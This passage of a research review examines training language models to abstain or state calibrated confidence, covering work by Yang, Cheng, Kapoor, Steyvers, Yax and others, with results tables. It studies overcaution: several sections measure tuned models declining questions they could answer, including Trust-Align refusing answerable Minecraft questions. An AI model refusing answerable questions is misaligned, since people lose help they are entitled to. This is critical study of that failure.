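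Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on 8,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly, and compared several ways of writing the target responses. The simplest pairs known questions with a correct answer and unknown ones with an apology instead of an answer. Two others state a degree of confidence before the answer, one in words ("I'm fairly confident that") and the other as a percentage. The last uses all ten answers sampled from the model for each question. If nine are right and one is wrong, the question appears in the training set ten times, nine with a right answer and one with the apology.

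They scored the results with three numbers. *Prudence* is the share of questions the model declines, out of those it got wrong or declined before training and still doesn't get right. This is nearly abstention recall. *Over-conservativeness* is what this report calls over-abstention. The *honesty score* is the average of prudence and 100 minus over-conservativeness. It is close to 100 times the AUROC of the decision to answer, and a model that answers everything or declines everything scores 50.

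The models were tested on new TriviaQA questions and on three different kinds of question. Non-AmbigQA contains real search queries with clear answers. PUQA asks who wrote each of 1,000 scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have seen. PKQA contains 1,000 easy questions that the model itself wrote and had answered correctly. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter model, and each triple gives prudence, over-abstention and honesty score, in that order.

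| Version | TriviaQA | Non-AmbigQA | PUQA declined | PKQA declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told it may decline | 34 / 13 / 61 | 20 / 5 / 57 | 29% | 2% |
| Answer or apology | 48 / 10 / 69 | 31 / 10 / 61 | 34% | 8% |
| Confidence in words | 59 / 11 / 74 | 51 / 14 / 69 | 80% | 4% |
| Confidence as a percentage | 61 / 12 / 74 | 47 / 12 / 68 | 87% | 5% |
| All ten samples | 68 / 16 / 76 | 65 / 24 / 70 | 86% | 9% |

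The versions trained with graded confidence declined at least 80% of the PUQA questions and at most 5% of the PKQA ones, so they weren't declining everything unfamiliar in style. This is better evidence of transfer than R-Tuning's refusal rates. PUQA and PKQA are extremes, though, and every PUQA question has the same wording, which makes the type easy to spot. On Non-AmbigQA, where known and unknown questions are mixed, honesty scores were 5 to 8 points lower than on TriviaQA but still well above those of the untrained model with a prompt. The version trained on all ten samples had the highest honesty score on both datasets, but its over-abstention rose from 16% on TriviaQA to 24% on Non-AmbigQA. R-Tuning models were also more cautious on new questions.

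The training carried over much less well when the question format changed. When Yang and colleagues gave the trained models MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the models nearly always picked an option. The version that expresses confidence in words declined only 2.6% of the questions it should have declined, and the ten-sample version declined 9.5%. Adding just 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 TriviaQA training questions raised the ten-sample version's share to 79%, but it then declined 45% of the questions the untrained model had got right, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 34%. The same addition raised the share for the version that expresses confidence in words only to 15%. R-Tuning's results on MMLU don't contradict this, because Zhang and colleagues had trained on MMLU questions.

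### A score that declining everything would win

Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with TriviaQA labels and tested it on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. Their main score, the *truthful rate*, is the share of questions the model either answers correctly or rightly declines. Under their strict rule, the model before this training counted as knowing the answers to 45% of TriviaQA questions but only 25% of Natural Questions.

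They compared supervised fine-tuning with methods that train on pairs of responses. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns to favour a correct answer over "I don't know" for questions it can answer, and "I don't know" over a wrong answer for questions it can't. The pairs for known questions directly penalise declining too often, which supervised fine-tuning does not do. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, uses a reward model trained on the same pairs.

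| Method | TriviaQA: truthful rate | Natural Questions: right answers | Natural Questions: right refusals | Natural Questions: truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline every question | 55.0% | 0% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Prompt only | 66.9% | 19.8% | 41.7% | 61.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.8% | 15.9% | 54.0% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 77.9% | 20.9% | 45.6% | 66.5% |
| PPO | 76.5% | 23.1% | 42.1% | 65.2% |

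The first row isn't in Cheng and colleagues' paper but follows from the labels. On Natural Questions, a model that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher than every trained model. The best trained model, which used labels from all the thresholds at once, reached 72.3%. Cheng and colleagues took the high truthful rates as a sign that the behaviour generalises. The rates don't show this for supervised fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model declined more and gave fewer right answers than the prompted model, and a general shift towards declining would also produce that result.

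The results for DPO and PPO are more convincing. Both produced more correct answers and more correct refusals than the prompt did. The gains are small, about 1 point in correct answers and 4 in correct refusals for DPO, but refusing more often can't be the whole explanation, because that alone would have reduced the number of correct answers.

Another test set, ALCUNA, contains only questions about invented entities, so it has the same weakness as R-Tuning's unanswerable questions. The prompted model already declined 92% of ALCUNA's questions, and supervised fine-tuning raised this to 98%.

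To test whether the labels had to match the model, Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on labels made for Mistral and Baichuan 2, two other models of about the same size. The truthful rate on TriviaQA fell from 75% to 69% with the Mistral labels and 62% with the Baichuan 2 labels. But these labels also included more "I don't know" targets, and Llama 2 became more cautious. It declined 61% of the questions it knew with the Mistral labels and 81% with the Baichuan 2 labels, compared with 43% with its own. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of mismatched labels from the effect of greater caution, so the drop in truthfulness isn't good evidence of self-knowledge.

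### Does such training fail outside its own domain?

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, were more pessimistic, arguing that training-based methods "might struggle to generalize across knowledge domains" because they rely on patterns in the training questions. They compared 11 existing abstention methods, using Mistral-7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT, on MMLU, HellaSwag (commonsense questions), Knowledge Crosswords (multi-fact puzzles) and a task of identifying propaganda techniques in news articles. One method was fine-tuning in which an abstention message replaces each wrong answer, much as in R-Tuning's replacement variant.

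This fine-tuning was one of the two strongest existing methods. With ChatGPT on HellaSwag, it correctly chose whether to answer or abstain 75% of the time, more often than any other method, including Feng and colleagues' own two, in which several models check one another's answers. But on Knowledge Crosswords, most of the training puzzles were too hard for the model, so most of the targets were abstentions, and the tuned model abstained on every test question.

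In the main experiments, each dataset supplied its own training and test questions, so the tuned model collapsed on the same kind of puzzle it had trained on, which isn't a failure of transfer. The cause was an imbalance between "answer" and "abstain" in the training set, which Yang and colleagues had avoided by choosing equal numbers of known and unknown questions. The best support for Feng and colleagues' claim comes from Yang and colleagues, whose trivia-trained models almost stopped declining to answer when the questions offered options.

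### A 2026 test of models already tuned to abstain

The early experiments leave open whether training a model to decline makes it better at telling questions it can answer from those it can't, or only more likely to decline. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, addressed this with three models that other researchers had already tuned to abstain: two versions of Trust-Align, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Abstain-R1, with 3 billion. They used questions about the video game *Minecraft*, whose wiki records when each page appeared. Models could search the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, and each question came with five retrieved passages.

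The answers to 700 questions were in that version of the wiki, while the answers to another 300 were only in pages created later. One of the 300 asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides, but the retrieved passages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond. The correct response is to say that the information is missing. A model that says the item doesn't exist gets no credit, because the passages don't support that claim.

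Without any tuning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct correctly abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. Its tuned counterpart, Trust-Align 3B, did so on 89.3%, compared with an average of 56.4% for the 40 configurations of ordinary models. But Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its answer accuracy fell. Answer accuracy counts a declined question as zero, so it could not have exceeded 43.6%. The ordinary configurations, many of them much larger models, had an average answer accuracy of 68.5%.

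Missing passages explain few of these refusals. The search returned the passage with the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, so Trust-Align 3B must have declined at least 47% of the answerable questions even though it had that passage. Some of those refusals may still have been sensible, if a 3-billion-parameter model would have misread the passage. However, Thakur and colleagues found that the tuned models abstained on answerable questions that other models answered correctly.

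They also plotted correct abstention against the share of answerable questions attempted, for every model. The ordinary models form a frontier, along which doing better on one measure means doing worse on the other. All three tuned models lie on or near this frontier, and none goes beyond it. They abstain more and attempt fewer answerable questions than the models they started from. Reaching a frontier set partly by much larger models is an achievement for a small model, but tuning mostly made the models more cautious, with about the drop in attempts that the ordinary models' trade-off would predict.

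Two differences limit the comparison with the trivia experiments. Trust-Align comes from work on answering only from supplied documents, so its training doesn't exactly match R-Tuning or similar methods. The models also had to judge whether the passages and their own memory together were enough to answer, whereas the trivia questions tested memory alone.

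## Confidence training carried from general knowledge to medicine and law

A model trained to decline either answers a question or doesn't, so it's hard to tell whether its judgement has improved or it has only become more cautious. Stated confidence makes this easier to tell, because AUROC doesn't rise when a model just lowers all its percentages. Two groups trained models to state their confidence, using supervised fine-tuning, and tested them on subjects and question formats outside the training data. The later group's tests included medicine and law.

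### Learning from graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues used six open models: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. They drew about 20,000 training questions from 16 existing datasets covering school science, common sense, reading comprehension and logical inference. Each model answered the questions, then a program marked the multiple-choice answers against the key and GPT-3.5 Turbo marked the free-text answers. In five subject areas used for testing, GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates of a model's accuracy differed from those of human graders by an average of 8.7 percentage points, about half the error from searching each answer for the correct phrase.

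They then trained three versions of a predictor that takes a question and the model's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right.

- **Probe.** The model's weights stay fixed, and a small neural network reads the activations in the last layer.
- **LoRA.** The same small network reads the last layer, but training also changes the model underneath it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this cheaply by adding small trainable matrices to the existing weights.
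- **LoRA with a prompt.** The model receives the question "is the answer correct?" in words and chooses between "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The probability of "ii" is the confidence.

If the probe does as well as the two LoRA versions, the model's activations already contain the needed information in usable form. If only the LoRA versions do well, training had to change the activations first.

In all three versions, the original model writes the answers and the trained predictor only assesses them. In the LoRA versions, a penalty keeps the tuned model's probabilities for the answer text close to the original model's. The penalty improved calibration, reducing average ECE across the six models from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC hardly changed (70.2% without the penalty and 71.6% with it).

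Kapoor and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, which was not part of the training data. They used both its usual four-option form and a version without options, where the models had to write their own answers. The fine-tuned predictors beat the untrained models' confidence on both. On the version without options, the weakest fine-tuned model, Llama 2 7B, separated right from wrong answers better than any untrained model, including Llama 3. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000, and adding more helped less after about 5,000.

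### Where the probe fell short

The probe did well enough on multiple-choice questions to beat the untrained models. On questions without options, only LoRA with a prompt did well.

Kapoor and colleagues also trained predictors on multiple-choice questions and tested them on open-ended ones, and vice versa. Transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder. The probe failed to generalise in that direction, but LoRA with a prompt beat a probe trained on open-ended questions. In both directions, LoRA with a prompt did almost as well as a predictor trained on the test format.

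Changing the subject of the questions mattered less. The training questions leaned towards science and the humanities and included almost nothing on economics, government or sociology, yet LoRA with a prompt did about equally well on MMLU's social science subjects as on the others. This is good evidence of transfer to new subjects, although exam questions about economics and physics are still much alike.

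The probe may have been weak because it relied on which questions are hard instead of on whether the answer fits. Kapoor and colleagues also classified answers using general-purpose text embeddings, which summarise a text as a list of numbers and contain nothing from inside the answering model. On questions without answer options, these did about as well as the probe. They then kept the right-or-wrong labels but replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect options, so a predictor could learn only which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. A predictor trained this way, with LoRA and a prompt, also matched the probe, but it did much worse than one trained on the real answers. Such training therefore largely teaches which questions are difficult, though training with LoRA and a prompt on the real answers adds some ability to judge the answer itself.

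These results concern small models from 2023, and probes have since done better. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested linear probes, the simplest kind, on models that grade answers. It reports that on data like the training data, the probes were nearly always better calibrated than stated confidence, by 64% to 87% for Llama models. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), a trained probe had a better Brier score than stated confidence on TriviaQA for all three models tested, and on GSM8K maths problems for two of the three. Neither result contradicts Kapoor and colleagues' finding that the probe did worse when the format changed.

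### Unanswerable questions and code

Kapoor and colleagues also tested their predictors on both the answerable and unanswerable questions in SelfAware, a dataset from which R-Tuning had used only the unanswerable ones. LoRA with a prompt was well calibrated on the answerable questions and gave lower confidence than the untrained model on the unanswerable ones. The comparison with the untrained model is weak, because an overconfident model that learns to lower all its percentages will also lower them on unanswerable questions.

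Code was further from the training data, which contained no programming. The models wrote Python solutions to 62 easy problems from a coding competition site, and a solution counted as right if it passed all its tests. In the table, the untrained confidence is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its solution is right.

| Model | Solutions that were right | AUROC, untrained → trained | ECE, untrained → trained |
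|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 0.57 → 0.80 | 0.41 → 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.66 → 0.85 | 0.70 → 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.47 → 0.70 | 0.53 → 0.56 |

AUROC rose by about 0.2 for every model, while calibration got slightly worse for two of the three. The numbers are small, and Llama 2's AUROC rests on just two correct solutions. But the pattern matches Kadavath and colleagues' arithmetic test. On a new task, a model's confidence can still help separate right answers from wrong ones even when it is too high or too low overall.

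### Turning ten samples into a percentage

Kapoor and colleagues' approach needs a second set of weights to judge the answers. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) instead trained a single model to give an answer and its confidence together. They did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, training each on questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options), GSM8K and TriviaQA. Their paper, *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, also circulates as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*.

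They built the training targets as follows.

1. The model answers each question ten times, with random sampling.
2. The most frequent answer becomes the target answer. The share of the ten samples that agree with it is the consistency score, s.
3. For each value of s, the researchers work out a(s), the share of questions with that score in the dataset whose most frequent answer was right.
4. They add a random number ε between −0.05 and 0.05, so the target confidence is

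$$\hat{c}=a(s)+\varepsilon.$$

One MMLU-Pro question asks which property of light produces the colours in a soap bubble. Suppose eight of the ten samples choose option E, interference, so s = 0.8. Steyvers and colleagues give 0.35 as an example accuracy for that score on MMLU-Pro. If the random number is 0.02, the training target is "The answer is E and my confidence score is 0.37". Interference is the right answer, but if eight samples had chosen refraction, the target would have been refraction, also with 0.37, because the answer key affects the target only through the average a(s).

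The noise keeps the model from memorising a few values. Ten samples allow only a few different consistency scores. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini without noise, its stated percentages bunched around a few numbers, but with noise they spread out.

Step 3, the mapping from consistency to accuracy, matters more. GPT-4.1-mini often repeated the same wrong answer, so its raw consistency scores were badly calibrated. On the test questions, their ECE was 0.32 for MMLU-Pro, 0.33 for GSM8K and 0.16 for TriviaQA. A model that learned to state its raw consistency perfectly would be just as badly calibrated. After training on each dataset with the mapping to accuracy, GPT-4.1-mini had an ECE of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.08, respectively.

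The mapping has little effect on discrimination within a dataset, because it doesn't change the order of the scores as long as accuracy rises with consistency. The raw scores had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.80 and 0.79 on the three datasets. After training, the confidence percentage that GPT-4.1-mini stated with a single answer had AUROCs of 0.68, 0.76 and 0.83, so it separated right from wrong answers about as well as consistency across ten answers had before.

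In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models to hedge according to their consistency, not their accuracy. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a trivia set, and added a phrase to each answer based on how many of the other samples agreed with it. An answer with 60% agreement became "likely", and one with more than 90% became "certain". They scored how well the phrases matched the model's consistency, with 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 for no relation. For OLMo2 13B, an open model, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, and to 0.76 and 0.77 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which were not in the training data. Hedging by consistency therefore carried over almost fully between sets of trivia questions, though Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that these are not strictly different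 domains. The score doesn't measure truth, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer and calls it certain gets a perfect score.

### What happened on medicine and law

Steyvers and colleagues tested the trained models on three further datasets. TruthfulQA pairs a true statement with a popular misconception. MetaMedQA has 1,373 medical exam questions, most of them about a patient's case. Each has six options, including "none of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer", and some have no right answer among the medical options. Griot and colleagues, who created MetaMedQA, had concluded from it that language models lack the self-assessment needed for reliable medical reasoning. LegalBench has legal reasoning questions, such as whether a cited case supports a given passage.

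The table shows both models before and after training on all three training datasets together.

| Test questions | GPT-4.1-mini: AUROC | GPT-4.1-mini: ECE | Llama 3.1 70B: AUROC | Llama 3.1 70B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.51 → 0.71 | 0.54 → 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.62 → 0.84 | 0.66 → 0.05 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.27 → 0.08 |
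| TruthfulQA | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.08 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.54 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.08 |

For GPT-4.1-mini, averaged over the number of questions, ECE fell by 0.57 and AUROC rose by about 0.17 on new questions from the training datasets. On the three unseen datasets, ECE fell by only 0.03 and AUROC rose by 0.05. The modest AUROC gain was not statistically significant on LegalBench. Llama 3.1 70B gained much more on medicine, where its confidence before training was close to useless.

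The drop in ECE on the training datasets is less impressive than it looks. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini nearly always stated a confidence between 0.85 and 0.95. When a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy and ECE gives the average confidence. That is 0.30 + 0.61 = 0.91 on MMLU-Pro, 0.81 + 0.10 = 0.91 on TruthfulQA, 0.58 + 0.33 = 0.91 on LegalBench, and 0.69 + 0.23 = 0.92 on MetaMedQA. The untrained model stated about the same confidence on exam questions, popular myths and law, so its ECE mostly reflected how many questions it got wrong.

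Steyvers and colleagues had also made their training and test sets harder. To balance the data, they removed a large share of the many questions that got ten identical answers. This cut GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on the MMLU-Pro questions from 54% on the full set to 31% on the test set. With an average confidence of 0.91, ECE before training would have been about 0.37 on the full set instead of 0.61.

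Training probably lowered the models' confidence in general, which would explain why calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1-mini answered 81% of those questions correctly and stated about 91% confidence before training, so it was only 10 points overconfident. Its answers to the training questions were right about 30% of the time on average, so the confidence it learned there would have been too low for TruthfulQA. Llama 3.1 70B got 80% right, and its ECE also rose, from 0.08 to 0.18. Lower confidence helped on MetaMedQA and LegalBench, where the untrained models were more overconfident. Part of the ECE improvement on medicine and law may therefore come from this general lowering rather than from better judgement of individual answers. The lowering can't explain the AUROC gains, and better answers don't explain the gains either, because accuracy hardly changed.

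Medicine and law were also partly familiar from training, since health and law are two of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects. All three unseen datasets are multiple choice, like MMLU-Pro. The datasets and the kinds of reasoning were new, but the results would be stronger evidence of transfer if the training data had excluded health and law. Research on medical questions with images is further behind. According to *Just how sure are you?*, no earlier method had trained calibration into models for such questions, and medical work had relied on prompting.

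### Training on one dataset at a time

Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini on each dataset separately and tested it on the other two. Each cell gives AUROC and then ECE.

| Test questions | Untrained | Trained on MMLU-Pro | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.68 / 0.05 | 0.62 / 0.08 | 0.55 / 0.20 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.61 / 0.16 | 0.76 / 0.04 | 0.63 / 0.38 |
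| TriviaQA | 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.78 / 0.04 | 0.71 / 0.10 | 0.83 / 0.08 |

When the training and test datasets matched, AUROC rose by 0.16 on average. When they didn't, it rose by 0.05 on average, and training on maths lowered it on trivia. ECE improved for every pair of training and test datasets, sometimes to nearly the level of matched training. Training on GSM8K brought ECE on MMLU-Pro down to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.62. Both datasets were hard for the model, so low confidence was appropriate on both. The model could therefore be well calibrated on MMLU-Pro without being very good at telling which of its answers were right.

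Training on trivia helped least elsewhere, and it also did some damage. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21% to 6%, an exception to Steyvers and colleagues' general finding that accuracy stayed about the same. The AUROC of 0.63 in that cell therefore comes from a model that had almost stopped solving the problems. (Even 21% is low for such simple problems, probably because the model had to give the number straight away, without written working.)

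### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

A model can also express confidence by choosing between questions instead of giving a percentage. In the comparison task, Steyvers and colleagues showed the model two questions, asked which one it was more likely to get right, and had it answer both. They built the training examples from pairs of questions with different consistency scores, with the higher-scoring question as the correct choice.

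If the model used one internal estimate of uncertainty for both tasks, training on either should improve the other. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results on the unseen datasets after each kind of training, which always used all three training datasets. The upper half gives the AUROC of the stated confidence. The lower half gives the share of pairs in which the model picked the question with the higher consistency score. In both halves, 0.5 is chance.

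| Task and test questions | Untrained | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Rating, MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Rating, LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Comparing, TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Comparing, MetaMedQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Comparing, LegalBench | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

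Training to compare improved comparisons on all three unseen datasets but did not improve ratings, and training to rate did not improve comparisons. One would not expect comparison training to improve calibration, since it includes no percentages. It did lower ECE on LegalBench from 0.33 to 0.27, but only because accuracy rose from 58% to 66% while confidence stayed high. It is more surprising that AUROC did not improve, because both tasks require the model to rank questions.

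Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns rating and comparing as separate routines. The experiment can't settle this, because it only measures the model's outputs. The model might have one estimate of its uncertainty and learn separately how to turn it into a percentage and into a choice. They allow for this possibility when they ask whether joint training changes the estimate or only how the model expresses it.

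The failure is also less complete by a different measure. Steyvers and colleagues took pairs of questions where the model got one right and the other wrong, and counted how often it picked the one it got right. Training the model to rate its confidence raised that share on MetaMedQA from 0.66 to 0.74. Training it to compare its confidence in two questions raised the share there to 0.80 but lowered it on LegalBench from 0.70 to 0.66. Because a model can be consistently wrong, picking the question it answers more consistently is a different skill from picking the one it answered correctly. The first skill may be the one that carries over to unfamiliar material.

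Comparison training on a single dataset barely transferred to other datasets. GPT-4.1-mini chose the more consistent question in 72% to 75% of pairs when tested on the dataset it had trained on. On other datasets, its score changed by between −3 and +2 percentage points from its level before training. After training on GSM8K alone, it picked the correctly answered trivia question in 69% of the relevant pairs, down from 78% before training.

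Training on both tasks at once gave the best results on every unseen dataset in the table. On the three datasets combined, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.73 after training only to rate, and it got 73% of comparisons right, compared with 67% after training only to compare. ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.15 on medicine and from 0.20 to 0.15 on law. If the joint training pooled the two training sets, it used more than twice as many examples as training only to rate, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

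Llama 3.1 70B followed the pattern only for ratings. Joint training raised the average AUROC on the unseen datasets from 0.70 to 0.74 and lowered ECE to 0.05 on MetaMedQA and 0.03 on LegalBench, but left it at 0.18 on TruthfulQA. The model's comparisons were slightly worse after joint training (0.66) than after comparison training alone (0.69). With only two models, it is hard to say which result is typical.

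## What a trained confidence score tracks on unfamiliar questions

Steyvers and colleagues built their training targets from the consistency of sampled answers, rescaled to match accuracy. Yax and colleagues left consistency out of the targets and trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy. On questions far from the training data, the predictions still tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. Consistency and accuracy differ most when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

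### Accuracy and consistency on one question

All the questions are multiple choice, with four or ten options, and the models answer without written reasoning. One can therefore read a model's probability for each option directly, without sampling. Yax and colleagues define a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour. For M options with probabilities p₁ to p_M,

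$$\text{Con}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\log p_j.$$

H is the entropy of the probabilities. It is zero if one option has all the probability and log M if all M options have equal probability, so consistency runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete certainty. For example, if a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, consistency is 0 when each city has a probability of 0.25 and 1 when one city has all the probability.

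| Probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 99% on Canberra, the rest spread evenly | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 50% on Canberra, 50% on Sydney | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% on each city | 0.25 | 0 |
| 99% on Sydney, the rest spread evenly | 0.003 | 0.95 |

The Sydney answer is almost always wrong, but it has the same consistency as the Canberra answer.

To make the training targets, Yax and colleagues recorded each original model's accuracy on every training question. They then added LoRA matrices and a linear probe that reads the last layer and outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1. As with P(IK), the model gives its confidence before it answers. Training minimises

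$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[(c_\phi(q)-\text{Acc}_\theta(q))^2\bigr]\Bigr)^{1/2},$$

where θ stands for the original weights and φ for the adapted ones. The targets come from the original model because the adapted one can no longer answer questions.

This loss can favour consistency even though it has no term for it. If a model can't tell its firm right answers from its firm wrong ones, it minimizes the loss by giving them all the same confidence, equal to their average accuracy. If 80% of its firm answers are right, the Sydney answer also gets a confidence of 0.8.

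### Results on held-out subjects

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, the medical exam set MedMCQA, and a set of arithmetic problems that Yax and colleagues generated. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a four-option and a ten-option version, making five datasets in total. Each category went entirely into either the training set or the test set. The test categories were computer science, history and philosophy for MMLU-Pro; ophthalmology, physiology and skin for MedMCQA; and multiplication by a one-digit number for the arithmetic set.

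Before training, the confidence percentages the models stated had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test sets, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it had risen for every model on every dataset.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of training, because the two figures come from different formats. The untrained models wrote a percentage, while a probe produced the trained models' scores. An untrained probe produces arbitrary numbers, so it couldn't provide a baseline. The chat models were also prompted without their usual chat formatting, which may have made their written percentages worse. Untrained percentages can be more informative, as in Steyvers and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1-mini on medical questions.

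A harder baseline would be the untrained model's output consistency. On MedMCQA, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was high on questions it nearly always got right, lower on questions in between, and high again on many questions it nearly always got wrong. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of guessing among four options, although the model did worse than that on many questions. A score that doesn't separate consistent right answers from consistent wrong ones would produce this pattern.

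On four-option sums the result reversed. The same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

### Nearby and distant questions

Yax and colleagues suspected that the arithmetic results differed because the test questions were so close to the training ones. The models had trained on adding and subtracting one-digit numbers and on multiplying by two- and three-digit numbers. The test task, multiplying by a one-digit number, lay between these, whereas philosophy doesn't lie between physics and law in the same way.

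To test this, they ran a five-by-five comparison, in which models trained on each dataset took the test questions from all five. They summarised the results as

$$\Delta r=r(c,\text{Acc})-r(c,\text{Con}),$$

which is positive if confidence follows accuracy more closely and negative if it follows consistency more closely. The table also includes a second experiment, with the probe halfway through the network.

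| Trained on | Tested on | Δr, probe at the end | Δr, probe in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | Sums | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| Sums | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

When the probe was placed at the end, the confidence scores of models trained on sums tracked accuracy on sums and answer consistency on other questions. The scores of models trained on the other datasets tracked consistency everywhere, including on sums. A score therefore tracks accuracy on sums only when the model was trained on similar sums.

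Yax and colleagues then looked at individual questions. They used a separate model to turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measured the average distance from each test question to the 100 nearest training questions. For each test question they also calculated

$$\Delta e=|\text{Acc}-c|-|\text{Con}-c|,$$

which is negative if the confidence is closer to accuracy and positive if it is closer to consistency. Δe rose with distance, with a correlation of 0.49, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation (0.49² ≈ 0.24).

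That correlation may depend heavily on the sums, which make up 24,000 of the 38,581 test questions. The sums all have nearly the same wording, so they are close to each other and far from the other questions. With the probe in the middle of the network, where confidence no longer followed accuracy on sums, the correlation fell to 0.07. So the evidence that confidence follows consistency on new subjects is stronger than the evidence for a gradual change with distance.

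### Consistency comes first in training

On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the models' confidence at first followed consistency more closely than accuracy on both training and test questions. With more training, it came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but it still followed consistency more closely on the test questions. The models seem to have memorised which training questions they get wrong. On sums, confidence followed consistency only briefly before it began to follow accuracy more closely on both training and test questions.

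Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because the model draws on a property of its own state that is available for any question. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching the model succeed and fail on a subject. An observer who has seen a model fail at long multiplication can predict more failures there but learns little about how well it answers history questions.

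Confidence might follow consistency only because the probe sits at the last layer, which directly determines the answer probabilities, and reads off how concentrated they are. To test this, Yax and colleagues retrained every model with the probe in the middle of the network. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test sets fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence followed consistency on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA as strongly as before. The model must therefore carry some information about how settled its answer is well before the last layer.

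### Firm errors that go undetected

Suppose a developer trains a model's confidence score on general knowledge questions, then uses the model to answer questions about drugs, having it abstain when its confidence is below 70%. If the model wavers between two drugs, its confidence will be low and it will correctly abstain. But if it firmly picks the wrong drug, its confidence will be high and the user will get the wrong answer. Raising the threshold won't help much, because firm right answers have about the same confidence as firm wrong ones.

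The experiment's limits leave room for exceptions, and they don't all affect this conclusion equally.

- **Multiple choice.** Consistency is easy to define when a model chooses among fixed options. In open answers, the same fact can appear in many wordings, so confidence could follow something else.
- **No written reasoning.** A model that works through a problem may find its own mistake. This probably helps more with calculations than with false facts that the model learned in pretraining.
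- **Small models.** Most had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and all ran at reduced numerical precision (4 bits) to save memory. Larger models get more questions right, so consistency should be a better guide to their accuracy on average, but their remaining firm errors may be just as hard to spot.

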